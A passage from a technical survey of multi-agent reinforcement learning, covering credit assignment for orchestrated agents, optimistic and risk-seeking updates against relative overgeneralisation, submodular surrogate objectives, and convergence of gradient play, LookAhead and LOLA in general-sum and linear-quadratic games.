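| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.4 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
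| MATH | 37.7 | 37.6 | 5.6 | 15.2 |
| DROP | 69.2 | 67.9 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| MBPP | 81.1 | 63.8 | 5.1 | 15.7 |
| HumanEval | 83.7 | 76.5 | 9.9 | 18.1 |

On code, removing the pairwise term lowered accuracy by 17 points on MBPP and 7 on HumanEval. The drop may come from the test-and-repair tool, which is useful only once a program exists, so its benefit depends on an earlier decision. All four code runs with the pairwise term used the tool, and none of the runs without the term did. On the other benchmarks, the term changed accuracy by about a point or less, and its main benefit was lower cost. When the charge per token was about 13 times higher, the term raised accuracy on GSM8K by 13 points but lowered it on DROP by half a point.

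Liu and Xiong also compared IAPO with fifteen published systems that use the same model, letting IAPO vote over several attempts within the token budget of the strongest rival. IAPO led that rival by 9.7 points on MBPP, 3.6 on DROP and 2.3 on GSM8K, and was about level with it on MATH and HumanEval. This comparison is less informative than the ablation, because IAPO's evidence finder could search the document while the other systems had to read all of it.

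Training also uses many tokens, about 170 million in one MBPP run. A single IAPO attempt saves about 117,000 tokens per problem compared with DyLAN, the strongest rival on that benchmark, so the savings offset the training tokens after roughly 1,450 problems.

In the coordination game, a leap would also reach the better corner. From $(0.1,0.1)$, the plan "both play 1" has a single-decision term of −1.26 and a pairwise term of 2.43, for a total gain of 1.17, while "both play 0" gains 0.17. Choosing the basin this way requires a search over complete plans, whose number grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

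### Training several agents together

Most of the theory carries over when the workers learn too. Liu and Xiong split every term of the expansion according to which agents make the decisions, so a pair can belong to one agent or two. They prove that the pairwise terms contain all the curvature between two different agents' parameters, whereas the single-decision objective has none. If two agents never act in the same run, their pairwise term is zero. The truncation bound also extends to this case, and it weights each agent's largest policy change by the number of times that agent acts. If each of $n$ learning agents acts once, the expansion ends after $n$ terms, so the pairwise objective is exact for two such agents.

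These results describe the objective and do not prove that agents converge when they learn jointly. The proofs of the escape theorem and the check on fresh data assume that only the orchestrator changes, and the benchmarks test only that case. Agents that learn separately would also have to communicate, as with the curvature methods, but one number per decision, in addition to the shared reward, would be enough.

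## Optimistic updates and reshaped objectives

Crediting pairs of decisions lets a team escape a saddle point, but two agents that start near $(0,0)$ in the coordination game still end there unless they search complete plans. The methods below move the boundary between the starting points that lead to each corner. Some change how an agent interprets a low return, and others replace the objective that the agents maximise.

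### Why agents abandon a good joint action

Suppose the partner plays action 1 with probability 0.2. Action 1 then earns −0.6 on average and action 0 earns −0.2, so the agent plays action 1 less often. That lowers the partner's average payoff from action 1, so the partner also plays it less. The low average comes from the partner's current behaviour, which is still changing. Against a partner who had learned to play action 1, action 1 would earn 1 every time.

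R. Paul Wiegand named this problem *relative overgeneralisation* in 2004. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes it as overfitting to partners whose policies have not yet converged. It gets worse as the penalty for a mismatch or the number of inferior actions grows. In a matrix game from *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 15 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 10 if neither does. Against a partner who picks at random, A earns −3 on average, while B and C each earn 2.67. A is the better choice only if the partner picks it more than about 45% of the time.

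The special StarCraft map on which Ye and colleagues' method beat MAPPO has the same structure. Three units face an enemy that explodes and damages everything around it, and they can kill it in time only if all three fire at it. If only one unit switches its fire to that enemy, the explosion still happens and the team kills a nearer, weaker enemy more slowly.

### Discounting low returns

An agent can give a low return less weight if a partner may have caused it. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced an extreme version of this in 2000, *distributed Q-learning*, in which an agent raises its estimate of an action's value but never lowers it. In the coordination game, after trying the combinations, each agent values action 1 at 1 and action 0 at 0, so both choose action 1. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds the global optimum in deterministic environments.

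Later methods are less extreme. *Hysteretic Q-learning* lets estimates fall, but more slowly than they rise. If the learning rate for decreases is a tenth of the rate for increases, an agent's long-run estimates in the coordination game favour action 1 once the partner plays it more than 8.9% of the time. With equal rates, the threshold is 33.3%. *Lenient learners* start out optimistic and gradually become ordinary averaging learners. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guides exploration with value estimates that only increase.

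Optimistic Q-learning works less well with neural networks, which already tend to overestimate values. In the cooking game Overcooked, Zhao and colleagues found that the most optimistic version of hysteretic Q-learning produced the highest value estimates and the worst performance. Their method, OptiMAPPO, makes the policy update optimistic instead. It modifies MAPPO, which raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers the probability of actions with negative ones. OptiMAPPO sets negative advantages to zero, and a softer version multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1.

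The effect on the coordination game is easy to calculate if both agents play action 1 with probability $p$. A mismatch always has a negative advantage, so clipping removes it. What remains is a comparison between the advantage of "both 1", which is $1-J$, and that of "both 0", which is $-J$ while $J$ is negative. The probability rises if

$$p\,(1-J) > (1-p)(-J), \qquad J=3p^2-2p,$$

which holds for $p>1/6$. Clipping therefore halves the threshold from $1/3$.

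On a 25-round matrix game called *climbing*, OptiMAPPO earned 275 (11 per round), while MAPPO and two methods with sequential updates earned 175, 175 and 150. In the *penalty* game, with penalties of 25 to 100 for a mismatch, it earned 250 and the other three methods each earned 50. Two general exploration methods, adding noise to the advantages and coordinating exploration through a shared hidden variable, ended at the same inferior joint actions as MAPPO. Across 19 tasks, including simulated robots in which different agents control different joints, OptiMAPPO beat strong baselines on 13 and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at the start on the robot tasks because it discards the information in negative advantages.

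There is little theory behind the clipped update. Zhao and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is a fixed point of it, so a team that has found that policy will stay there. But the update is zero at every deterministic joint policy, including $(0,0)$, so this result does not show that a team will leave a poor one.

### Optimism as risk-seeking

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace these rules of thumb with an explicit objective. To evaluate a joint policy $\pi$, the agents imagine a better joint policy $\hat\pi$ and pay a charge for how far it departs from $\pi$:

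$$V(s) = \max_{\hat\pi}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\hat\pi}\,Q(s,a) - \tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi)\Big] = \tfrac1\beta\log \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of joint action $a$ in state $s$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The right side is the *entropic risk measure*, which averages exponentials of the value and so gives good outcomes more weight than bad ones. A larger $\beta$ increases this weighting, and as $\beta$ goes to zero $V$ becomes the ordinary average.

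At the saddle $(1/3,1/3)$ of the coordination game, the true average reward is −0.33, while the optimistic value with $\beta=2$ is +0.14. The imagined policy plays "both 1" 62% of the time, compared with 11% under the actual policy, and mismatches 4.5% of the time instead of 44%. It is a correlated policy, like those in $k$-step evaluation, but the agents never have to execute or store it.

The gradient of $V$ has the usual form, with the exponential in place of the advantage. Each agent scores an action by

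$$\overline Q_i(s,a_i) = \tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\,e^{\beta Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})},$$

where $a_{-i}$ are the other agents' actions. It then moves its action probabilities in the direction of these scores and projects them back to permitted values. Alternatively, it switches outright to the action with the highest score.

In the coordination game, action 1 has the score $\frac1\beta\big(y e^{\beta} + (1-y)e^{-\beta}\big)$ against a partner who plays action 1 with probability $y$, and action 0 has the score $\frac1\beta\big(y e^{-\beta} + 1-y\big)$. The first is higher when

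$$y > \frac{1}{e^{\beta}+2}.$$

The paths of gradient play change accordingly. The saddle moves to the new threshold, and the dividing line moves with it.

| Strength $\beta$ | Threshold | Starts that end at $(0,0)$ | Threshold if a mismatch costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 22% | 0.476 |
| 1 | 0.212 | 9.0% | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 2.3% | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.4% | 0.047 |

With $\beta=2$, whether the penalty for a mismatch is 1 or 10 hardly matters, because the exponential of a large loss is close to zero either way. If each agent moves its probability of action 1 by 0.1 times the difference between the two scores, the pair goes from $(0.2,0.2)$ to $(1,1)$ in seven steps, whereas ordinary gradient play went from the same point to $(0,0)$ in four.

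Unlike a penalty on small probabilities, optimism also leaves the best joint policy in place. The imagined policy can never earn more than the optimum, so $V$ can't exceed the optimum, and it equals the optimum when all agents play the best joint policy. But $(0,0)$ remains a strict local optimum at any strength of optimism, because there is no uncertainty about a partner who never plays action 1. A team at $(p,p)$ escapes only if $\beta>\ln(1/p-2)$. At $p=0.01$ this threshold is 4.6, where a reward of 1 counts about 98 times as much as a reward of 0.

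Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a deterministic joint policy is a stationary point of the optimistic objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, provided every state can occur at the start. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

In the first experiment, two agents each move around a ring of four positions, and values are computed exactly. The agents do best together at position 2, but they incur a penalty of 10 if one slips to a neighbouring position. Staying together at position 4 is a safer but worse equilibrium. The ordinary learners mostly stayed at position 4, and the optimistic ones at position 2. In the second experiment, two agents tilt a table to keep a ball centred, and the evidence is weaker. Over 10 random seeds, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 on average, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and plain Q-learning 167.1. These gaps are no larger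 than the spread between seeds, although that spread was much smaller for the optimistic setting (1.6) than for plain Q-learning (4.1).

Evolutionary game theory supports the same mechanism. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) analyses where a large population spends its time when its members occasionally make mistakes in revising their actions, and those mistakes become rare. In games like the coordination game, where the better equilibrium is also at least as safe in the worst case, the population favours it whatever its members' attitude to risk. In a Stag Hunt, the outcome depends on that attitude. With the payoffs given in the section on penalties, the threshold for the better action is 0.6 for risk-neutral agents. A $\beta$ of about 0.23 lowers it to one half, and at larger values a large population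 of agents that best-respond with occasional mistakes favours the better equilibrium.

The better equilibrium may be fragile, though. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a Stag Hunt experiment in which the less risk-averse agents earned about 60 per team and the most risk-averse about 20. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the less risk-averse agents lost much of their return, while the most risk-averse lost very little.

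### When the environment itself is random

A low return may come from bad luck rather than the partner's action, and a high return from good luck. Suppose "both 0" in the coordination game pays +2 or −2 with equal probability, keeping its average at 0. An agent that averages $e^{\beta r}$ over its own experience with $\beta=2$ gets 27.3 for this gamble, compared with 7.4 for the certain reward of 1 from "both 1". The threshold for action 1 rises from 0.107 to 0.79, far above the 0.333 for an agent with no optimism. Distributed Q-learning also fails because it stores 2 as the value of action 0 and 1 as the value of action 1.

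The definition of $V$ above avoids this mistake because it is optimistic only about actions and averages over the next state in the ordinary way. The problem arises when an agent learns from samples and sees only its own action. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive their learning algorithm for deterministic transitions. It keeps running averages of $e^{\beta r}\,Z(s')^{\gamma}$, where $Z=e^{\beta V}$ and $s'$ is the next state. When transitions are random, these averages mix the effects of chance with those of the partners' choices. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their clipped update and suggest reducing the optimism when rewards are random, but leave testing this to future work.

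### Polarised joint values

A learner that observes everyone's actions during training can separate luck from partners. It first averages over the luck for each joint action, and applies the exponential afterwards. MAPPG, the method of Chen and colleagues, does this. A central *critic* (a network that estimates values) learns $Q(s,a)$ for joint actions, and each agent follows the policy gradient with $Q$ replaced by

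$$\exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_{\text{now}})\,]\big),$$

where $a_{\text{now}}$ consists of every agent's currently most probable action. Chen and colleagues call this *polarisation*. It stretches the distance between the best joint action and the others while squeezing the others together. Subtracting $Q(s,a_{\text{now}})$ keeps the exponential from overflowing and doesn't change the ranking of actions. In a one-step game with certain rewards, the rule ranks actions exactly as entropic optimism does, with $\alpha$ in the role of $\beta$. In the gamble above, the critic learns that "both 0" is worth 0, and the threshold for action 1 returns to 0.107 at $\alpha=2$.

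Chen and colleagues give a value of $\alpha$ that is large enough. Let $a^*$ be the best joint action and $a^{\text{sec}}$ the second best. Agent $i$ ranks its part of $a^*$ highest if

$$\alpha > \frac{\ln\big(1/\pi_{-i}(a^*_{-i}\mid s)\big)}{Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a^{\text{sec}})}.$$

The condition is sufficient because agent $i$'s part of $a^*$ scores at least $e^{\alpha Q(s,a^*)}$ times the probability that the partners play their parts, while any other action scores at most $e^{\alpha Q(s,a^{\text{sec}})}$. In the coordination game with a partner at 0.2, the condition requires $\alpha>1.61$, but 1.10 is enough.

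The required $\alpha$ grows with the number of agents. For ten agents who each choose among five actions at random, with a gap of 0.1 between the best two joint actions, $\alpha$ must be about 145. The best joint action then needs about two million times the weight of the runner-up, and the critic must estimate the value of a joint action that random play produces once in ten million attempts.

With a large enough $\alpha$, the joint policy converges to the global optimum. The proof makes strong assumptions:

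- every agent sees the full state, and each state has a single best joint action;
- the joint action values are known and stay fixed while the policies change;
- the policies are softmax with one score per state and action, and the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$;
- each agent learns against its partners' *initial* policies.

In practice, all four fail to some degree. MAPPG learns against the partners' current policies, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, and caps the exponential.

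In the matrix game with payoffs 15, −12 and 10, MAPPG was the only one of five methods whose agents both ended with A as their most probable action. After 10,000 steps the preference was still slight, with a probability of about 0.4 for A and 0.3 for each alternative. Agents that sampled from these policies would earn less than 1 on average, so the result depends on each agent taking its most probable action in the end. In a game with continuous actions, a broad hill leads to a reward of 0 and a narrow one to a reward of 5. MAPPG reached the narrow hill even in the worst of five runs, while three other methods climbed the broad one. One of these, MADDPG, had estimated the rewards accurately, which suggests that it failed because of how it used those estimates. MAPPG also outperformed five other policy-gradient methods on eight StarCraft maps.

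### One decision maker, then distillation

TAD, the sequential training method of Ye and colleagues, removes uncertainty about partners during training because each agent sees the choices made before its own. Agent $k+1$ acts on the state $(s,a_1,\dots,a_k)$, which adds those choices to the original state $s$. The reward and the next real state arrive after all $n$ agents have chosen. With the discount factor set to $\gamma^{1/n}$, every policy's value is its value in the original problem multiplied by the same constant, so the ranking of policies is unchanged.

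In the coordination game, agent 2 now sees agent 1's choice and learns to answer action 1 with action 1, which gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. Early in learning, agent 1 can still do better with action 0, for example when agent 2 answers with action 1 only 10% of the time. As long as agent 1 occasionally tries action 1, the trap disappears as agent 2's answer improves, because action 1 then leads to a reward of 1 and action 0 to 0.

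The guarantee of optimality requires full observation because each agent, once it acts alone, must work out what the others will do. In the second stage, *distillation*, the agents learn to imitate the joint policy. This is safe when that policy is deterministic. But if the joint policy plays "both 1" half the time and "both 0" the other half, two independent imitators each play action 1 with probability one half, and the team earns −0.25 on average instead of 0.5.

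The drawback is the number of states. Ten agents with five actions each create about 2.4 million intermediate states for every real one, so a network has to generalise across them, and the guarantee no longer applies exactly.

Ye and colleagues' implementation, built on the single-agent method PPO, solved a test combining ten matrix games, which none of six established methods solved. One of the matrices gives a reward of 8 for the best joint action, −12 if only one agent plays its part, and 0 otherwise. MAPPO settled on joint actions with a reward of 0. In StarCraft and a football simulator, the agents see only part of the state, so the theorem does not apply, but the distilled policies performed about as well as the sequential policies they imitated.

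### Surrogates for teams with diminishing returns

For some teams, there is an objective whose stationary points are all provably good. Suppose each agent picks one action from its own list, and the team's value depends on the set of actions chosen. The value is *submodular* if an action adds less when the team has already chosen more. The total area covered by cameras with overlapping views is an example. Assume also that adding an action never lowers the value and that choosing nothing is worth 0.

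Let $F(x)$ be the expected value when the agents choose independently with probabilities $x$, and let $f^*$ be the value of the best set of choices. *Gradient Methods for Submodular Maximization* (2017) shows that $F(x)$ is at least half of $f^*$ at every fixed point of projected gradient ascent. By diminishing returns, the partial derivatives of $F$ for the actions in the best set sum to at least $f^*-F(x)$. At a stationary point, this sum is at most $\langle x,\nabla F(x)\rangle$, which is at most $F(x)$ because $F$ is concave along any line from zero. Hence $f^*\le 2F(x)$.

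Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Continuous Submodular Maximization*, raise the half to $1-1/e$, about 0.632, by following a different gradient:

$$\nabla F^{s}(x)=\int_0^1 e^{z-1}\,\nabla F(zx)\,dz .$$

The point $zx$ scales down all probabilities, so each partner acts only a fraction $z$ of the time and otherwise does nothing. An action that duplicates a partner's contribution therefore keeps some credit. The improvement follows from the same inequality, now applied at every $zx$. At a stationary point of the surrogate,

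$$\int_0^1 e^{z-1}\big[f^*-F(zx)\big]dz \;\le\; \int_0^1 e^{z-1}\,\frac{d}{dz}F(zx)\,dz .$$

Moving the $F$ terms to one side gives the derivative of $e^{z-1}F(zx)$, which integrates to $F(x)$. This leaves $(1-1/e)\,f^*\le F(x)$. The weight $e^{z-1}$ gives the best bound of this type.

For example, suppose camera 1 can watch site A (worth 1) or B (0.9), and camera 2 can watch A or C (0.1). With camera 1 on A and camera 2 on C, the team earns 1.1, and it loses 0.1 if either camera switches alone. The best choice, with camera 1 on B and camera 2 on A, earns 1.9. Under the surrogate, camera 2's slope is 0.264 for A and 0.063 for C, so it moves toward A. Once camera 2 watches A more than 17% of the time, camera 1 moves to B.

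The surrogate can also lead a team away from the optimum. Suppose camera 1 can only watch A, and C is worth 0.2. Camera 2 should then watch C, for a total of 1.2, and ordinary gradient ascent finds this choice. The surrogate's slope is 0.264 for A and 0.126 for C, so camera 2 also watches A and the team's total is only 1. Switching to the ordinary gradient afterwards repairs this and keeps the guarantee, because exact ascent with small steps never lowers $F$.

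A surrogate step takes no more computation than an ordinary one, because the learner draws a single $z$ at random, with density proportional to $e^{z-1}$, and computes one gradient at $zx$. After about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, the value is within $\epsilon$ of the guaranteed fraction of the optimum, apart from a small loss in the fraction itself. In a test with 31 variables, Zhang, Deng and colleagues started at a local maximum with 53% of the optimal value. Ordinary gradient ascent stayed there despite noise in its gradients, while the surrogate version escaped and came close to the optimum.

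Two papers from 2025 adapt the idea to agents that communicate over a network while the objective changes from round to round. Both use the *curvature* $c$, which is 0 if the actions' contributions add up and 1 if some action can contribute nothing when combined with others. *Near-Optimal Online Learning for Multi-Agent Submodular Coordination* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) proves the guarantee in the third column of the table below. *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) improves it to the one in the fourth column, the best possible ratio, by adding to the surrogate a term for what each action contributes when every other action is present.

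| Curvature $c$ | Ordinary stationary points, $\frac{1}{1+c}$ | $\frac{1-e^{-c}}{c}$ | $1-\frac ce$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.885 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.787 | 0.816 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The earlier method uses a relaxation that could pick two actions for one agent, so it needs submodularity to turn the result into valid choices without loss. MA-SPL, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, uses the agents' policies directly, so it also covers objectives that are only roughly submodular. If an action's contribution to a smaller set is at least $\kappa$ times its contribution to a larger one, the guarantee rises from $\kappa^2/(1+\kappa^2)$ to $1-e^{-\kappa}$, or from 0.2 to 0.39 at $\kappa=0.5$.

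Over $T$ rounds, the team's total value falls short of the guaranteed fraction of the best possible total by at most order $\sqrt{P_T\,T/(1-\tau)}$, where $P_T$ measures how much the best joint choice changes over time and $\tau<1$ is larger when information spreads more slowly through the network. The network must be connected, but the agents don't all need to communicate directly with one another.

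For roughly submodular objectives, MA-SPL requires $\kappa$, which generally takes a lot of computation to find. A second algorithm, MA-MPL, doesn't require $\kappa$, but it uses about $T^{3/2}$ communications and $T^{5/2}$ evaluations of contributions, instead of $T$ of each. In simulations of sensors tracking moving targets, MA-SPL achieved a higher average value than the two algorithms of Zhang, Wan and colleagues.

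None of these guarantees helps with the coordination game, because action 1 there becomes more valuable when the partner also plays it, the opposite of diminishing returns.

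## Anticipating other learners when goals differ

When agents share an objective, or their game has a potential function, gradient play ascends a single function, and the agents should escape its saddle points. When agents' goals differ, gradient play may not ascend any single function, and a saddle point of the learning process may be the equilibrium that every agent would like to reach. In the methods below, each learner predicts how the others will update.

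### Gradient play that climbs nothing

Suppose agent 1 keeps its payoffs from the coordination game and agent 2 receives their negative. The slopes are $3y-1$ for agent 1 and $1-3x$ for agent 2, and $(1/3,1/3)$ is now the only Nash equilibrium. If $u$ and $v$ are the deviations of $x$ and $y$ from $1/3$, an update of size $\eta$ gives

$$u \leftarrow u+3\eta v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-3\eta u .$$

Each update rotates the pair around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+9\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.01$, a full turn takes about 210 updates and the distance doubles every 1,540 updates. Once the pair reaches the edges of the square, it keeps circling at a distance of about $1/3$.

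The *game Hessian* $M$ describes how each agent's slope changes with every agent's variables. If the game has a potential function, $M$ is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, and cycles cannot occur. In the contest, its eigenvalues are $\pm3i$, which describe pure rotation. If each agent controls one number, any smooth rule of motion is gradient play in some game, because we can define each agent's objective as the integral of its prescribed velocity over its own variable. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry mention the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a cycle, and the chaotic Lorenz system as examples.

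### Equilibria that gradient play avoids

Two rivals choose levels $x$ and $y$, and each wants to be at twice the other's level:

$$J_1=-\tfrac12(x-2y)^2,\qquad J_2=-\tfrac12(y-2x)^2 .$$

At $(0,0)$ both objectives are zero, the highest value either can take, and this is the only equilibrium. The slopes are $2y-x$ and $2x-y$. With $\eta=0.1$, each update shrinks the difference $x-y$ by 30% but raises the sum $x+y$ by 10%. A pair that starts at $(0.01,0.01)$ passes $(1,1)$ after 49 updates, where each agent has lost half a point, and the losses then grow without limit. (The game even has a potential, $2xy-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, which rises all the way.)

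Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry prove that this holds generally. Apart from degenerate cases, a local Nash equilibrium either attracts gradient play or is a strict saddle of it, which means that $M$ has eigenvalues with both positive and negative real parts. If the game Hessian is bounded and the steps are small enough, the set of starting points from which gradient play converges to strict saddles has zero volume, by the stable manifold argument used earlier for a single function. The result also holds with noisy gradients, provided the noise has some strength in every direction and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The noise that helps a team with a shared objective escape a saddle can drive these rivals away from their best outcome.

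Gradient play can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Let

$$J_1=-x^2-3xy,\qquad J_2=\tfrac12y^2+xy .$$

If agent 1 stays at $x=0$, agent 2 gains $y^2/2$ by moving away from $y=0$ in either direction, so $y=0$ is its worst action. But if agent 2 drifts upward, agent 1 responds by lowering $x$, which makes agent 2's slope $x+y$ negative and pushes $y$ back down. The eigenvalues of $M$ have real part $-1/2$, so $(0,0)$ is attracting.

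In a two-agent zero-sum game, an equilibrium attracts gradient play if each agent's objective curves strictly downward in its own variable. The contest above has no such curvature. Even in zero-sum games, some points that attract gradient play are not equilibria.

### Linear-quadratic games

The same failure occurs in a standard test problem of control theory. In a *linear-quadratic game*, several controllers steer one system whose state $z$ is a vector:

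$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+\sum_i B_iu_{i,t},\qquad u_{i,t}=-K_iz_t .$$

Agent $i$ picks the gain matrix $K_i$ to minimise the sum over time of $z^\top Q_iz+u_i^\top R_iu_i$. A single controller that follows the policy gradient reaches the optimum. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that several controllers doing the same may not even stay near an equilibrium.

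Every stationary point of these games is a Nash equilibrium, as long as the initial states cover all directions, so the only question is whether learners reach one. This is because, when the other agents' gains are fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-controller problem, in which a zero gradient implies an optimum.

Mazumdar and colleagues sampled games with two agents, a two-dimensional state and one control per agent, so each agent learns two gains. For each setting of the other parameters, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries uniform between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium of each game, and numerically checked the eigenvalues of the game Hessian there. The equilibrium was a strict saddle in 0% to 25% of the games, depending on the setting. When the first entry $b$ of agent 2's control vector was zero, the share was at least 5% at every setting tested. The paper also reports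 no strict saddles for $b$ between −0.5 and 0.5 at one combination of costs, which seems to conflict with the 5% at $b=0$.

In two of the games, policy gradient runs that started within 0.25 of the equilibrium moved away from it and ended in cycles. In one of these games, deviations along the fastest escape direction grow at a rate of 0.21, so with the step size of 0.05 they double in about 66 updates. Large steps do not cause the cycles. The average over a cycle is not the equilibrium, unlike in the contest above, where the average over a turn is $(1/3,1/3)$.

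Opposed goals are easier to handle in this setting. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves that three projected gradient methods reach the equilibrium when two agents have exactly opposite costs. Each method runs one agent's updates in an inner loop.

### Does noise restore convergence?

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, give a positive result for games that last $T$ steps, have a separate gain matrix for every step and add a random disturbance to the state. They study the natural policy gradient, which multiplies each agent's gradient by the inverse of the state's second-moment matrix. Convergence requires

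$$\frac{\sigma^5}{\|\Sigma^*\|} \;>\; 20\,(N-1)^2\,T^2d\;\frac{\|B\|^4\,(C+\psi)^4}{\sigma_Q^2\,\sigma_R^2}\left(\frac{\rho^{2T}-1}{\rho^2-1}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the smallest mean square of the initial state or the disturbance in any direction, $\Sigma^*$ is the sum of the state's second moments at the equilibrium, $N$ is the number of agents, and $d$ is the dimension of the state. $\|B\|$ is the size of the largest control matrix, $C$ is the largest equilibrium cost, and $\psi$ is the largest initial gap between an agent's cost and its equilibrium cost when the others play their equilibrium policies. $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_R$ are the smallest eigenvalues of the cost matrices, and $\rho$ bounds how much the controlled system can amplify the state in one step.

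In the proof, each agent's own update reduces its gap by a fixed fraction, while the other agents' errors distort its gradient. The condition makes this reduction larger than the distortion, so the total gap shrinks by a constant factor per update. With one agent, the right side of the condition is zero. If each agent's influence shrinks like $1/N$, the condition holds for large populations.

Hambly and colleagues argue that the noise smooths the costs and helps agents out of the traps that Mazumdar and colleagues found. Their own formulas do not support this for agents that know the system. The update is

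$$K_{i,t}\leftarrow K_{i,t}-2\eta\Big[R_iK_{i,t}-B_i^\top P_{i,t+1}\Big(A-\sum_jB_jK_{j,t}\Big)\Big],$$

where the matrix $P_{i,t+1}$ measures agent $i$'s future cost and follows from the gains and cost matrices alone. The disturbance appears nowhere, so the agents pass through the same policies at every noise level, including zero. The condition isn't really a demand for more noise either. If we multiply the initial second moments and the disturbance's variance by the same factor, the costs grow with them and both sides change equally.

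The experiment fits this reading. Hambly and colleagues reran one of the cycling games with $T=10$, and the error fell below 0.5% within 1,000 updates for noise variances from 0 to 10.

The finite horizon probably explains more. The last step's gains update independently of all other gains, so they can settle first, followed by those of the earlier steps. In the rerun game, the matrix that governs the last step has rows (1.02, 1) and (0.147, 0.157). Its eigenvalues, 1.17 and 0.011, are both positive, so the gains converge, but slowly. With $\eta=0.001$, the slow component shrinks by only a fifth in 10,000 updates. A run with that step size and a more distant start diverged, and Hambly and colleagues fixed this by making one agent's step size ten times larger or by starting nearer.

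Noise does matter for the ordinary policy gradient, which multiplies the bracket by the state's second moments, and for agents that have to estimate their gradients from samples. *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (2024) cites a later finite-horizon convergence proof that replaces the noise condition with diagonal dominance, which is more general. Roughly, an agent's effect on its own gradient must outweigh the other agents' effect on it.

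### Looking one step ahead

An agent can also allow for the others' next move. Suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to take an ordinary gradient step, and follows the slope of its objective at agent 2's predicted policy instead of the current one. To first order in $\eta$, its direction is

$$\nabla_1J_1+\eta\,\nabla_{12}J_1\,\nabla_2J_2 ,$$

where $\nabla_{12}J_1$ contains the second derivatives that link the two agents' variables. Let $g$ be the list of all agents' own gradients and $M_o$ the game Hessian with each agent's own block set to zero. The joint direction is then

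$$g_0=(I+\eta M_o)\,g .$$

Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser introduced this rule in 2010. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues call it *LookAhead* in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018).

In the contest, the extra term adds $-9\eta u$ and $-9\eta v$ to the slopes, which pulls the agents toward the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.01$, their distance from it now halves every 1,540 updates, the same number it took to double without the term. If the agents predict with a step of 0.1 but still move with a step of 0.01, the distance halves every 81 updates.

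*Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games* (Song, Wang and Zhang, 2019) separates the two lengths in this way. Its method projects the predicted policies onto valid probabilities and shortens the prediction when the actual policies stop changing but still differ from the predicted ones. For two agents, the paper proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game where each agent has two actions, in all zero-sum games, and in some larger classes. In any two-agent game, if the method converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Each agent must know the other's policy and gradient.

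### LOLA's shaping term

LookAhead treats the other agent's step as given. But that step depends on agent 1's policy, so agent 1 can also try to steer it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, differentiates through the predicted step:

$$\nabla_1J_1+\underbrace{\eta\,\nabla_{12}J_1\nabla_2J_2}_{\text{looking ahead}}+\underbrace{\eta\,\nabla_{12}J_2\nabla_2J_1}_{\text{shaping}} .$$

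The shaping term multiplies the effect of agent 1's change on agent 2's next step by the benefit agent 1 gets from that step. If $\chi$ is the list of these products for all agents, the LOLA direction is $g_0+\eta\chi$. The original version of LOLA left out the look-ahead term, but Letcher and colleagues keep it because their stability results depend on it.

When agents share an objective, LOLA only strengthens what gradient play already does. At $(0,0)$ in the coordination game, it changes each agent's slope from $-1$ to $-1-6\eta$ and doesn't move the dividing line between the two corners.

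When goals differ, the shaping term can be nonzero at an equilibrium and push the agents off it. Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with two riders on a tandem who face opposite ways. They should pedal in a coordinated way, so that $x\approx-y$, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards:

$$J_1=2x-(x+y)^2,\qquad J_2=2y-(x+y)^2 .$$

Both slopes are $2(1-S)$ with $S=x+y$, so gradient play stops when $S=1$. The shaping term there is 4 for each rider. Each pushes harder in the expectation that the other will yield, and LOLA comes to rest only at

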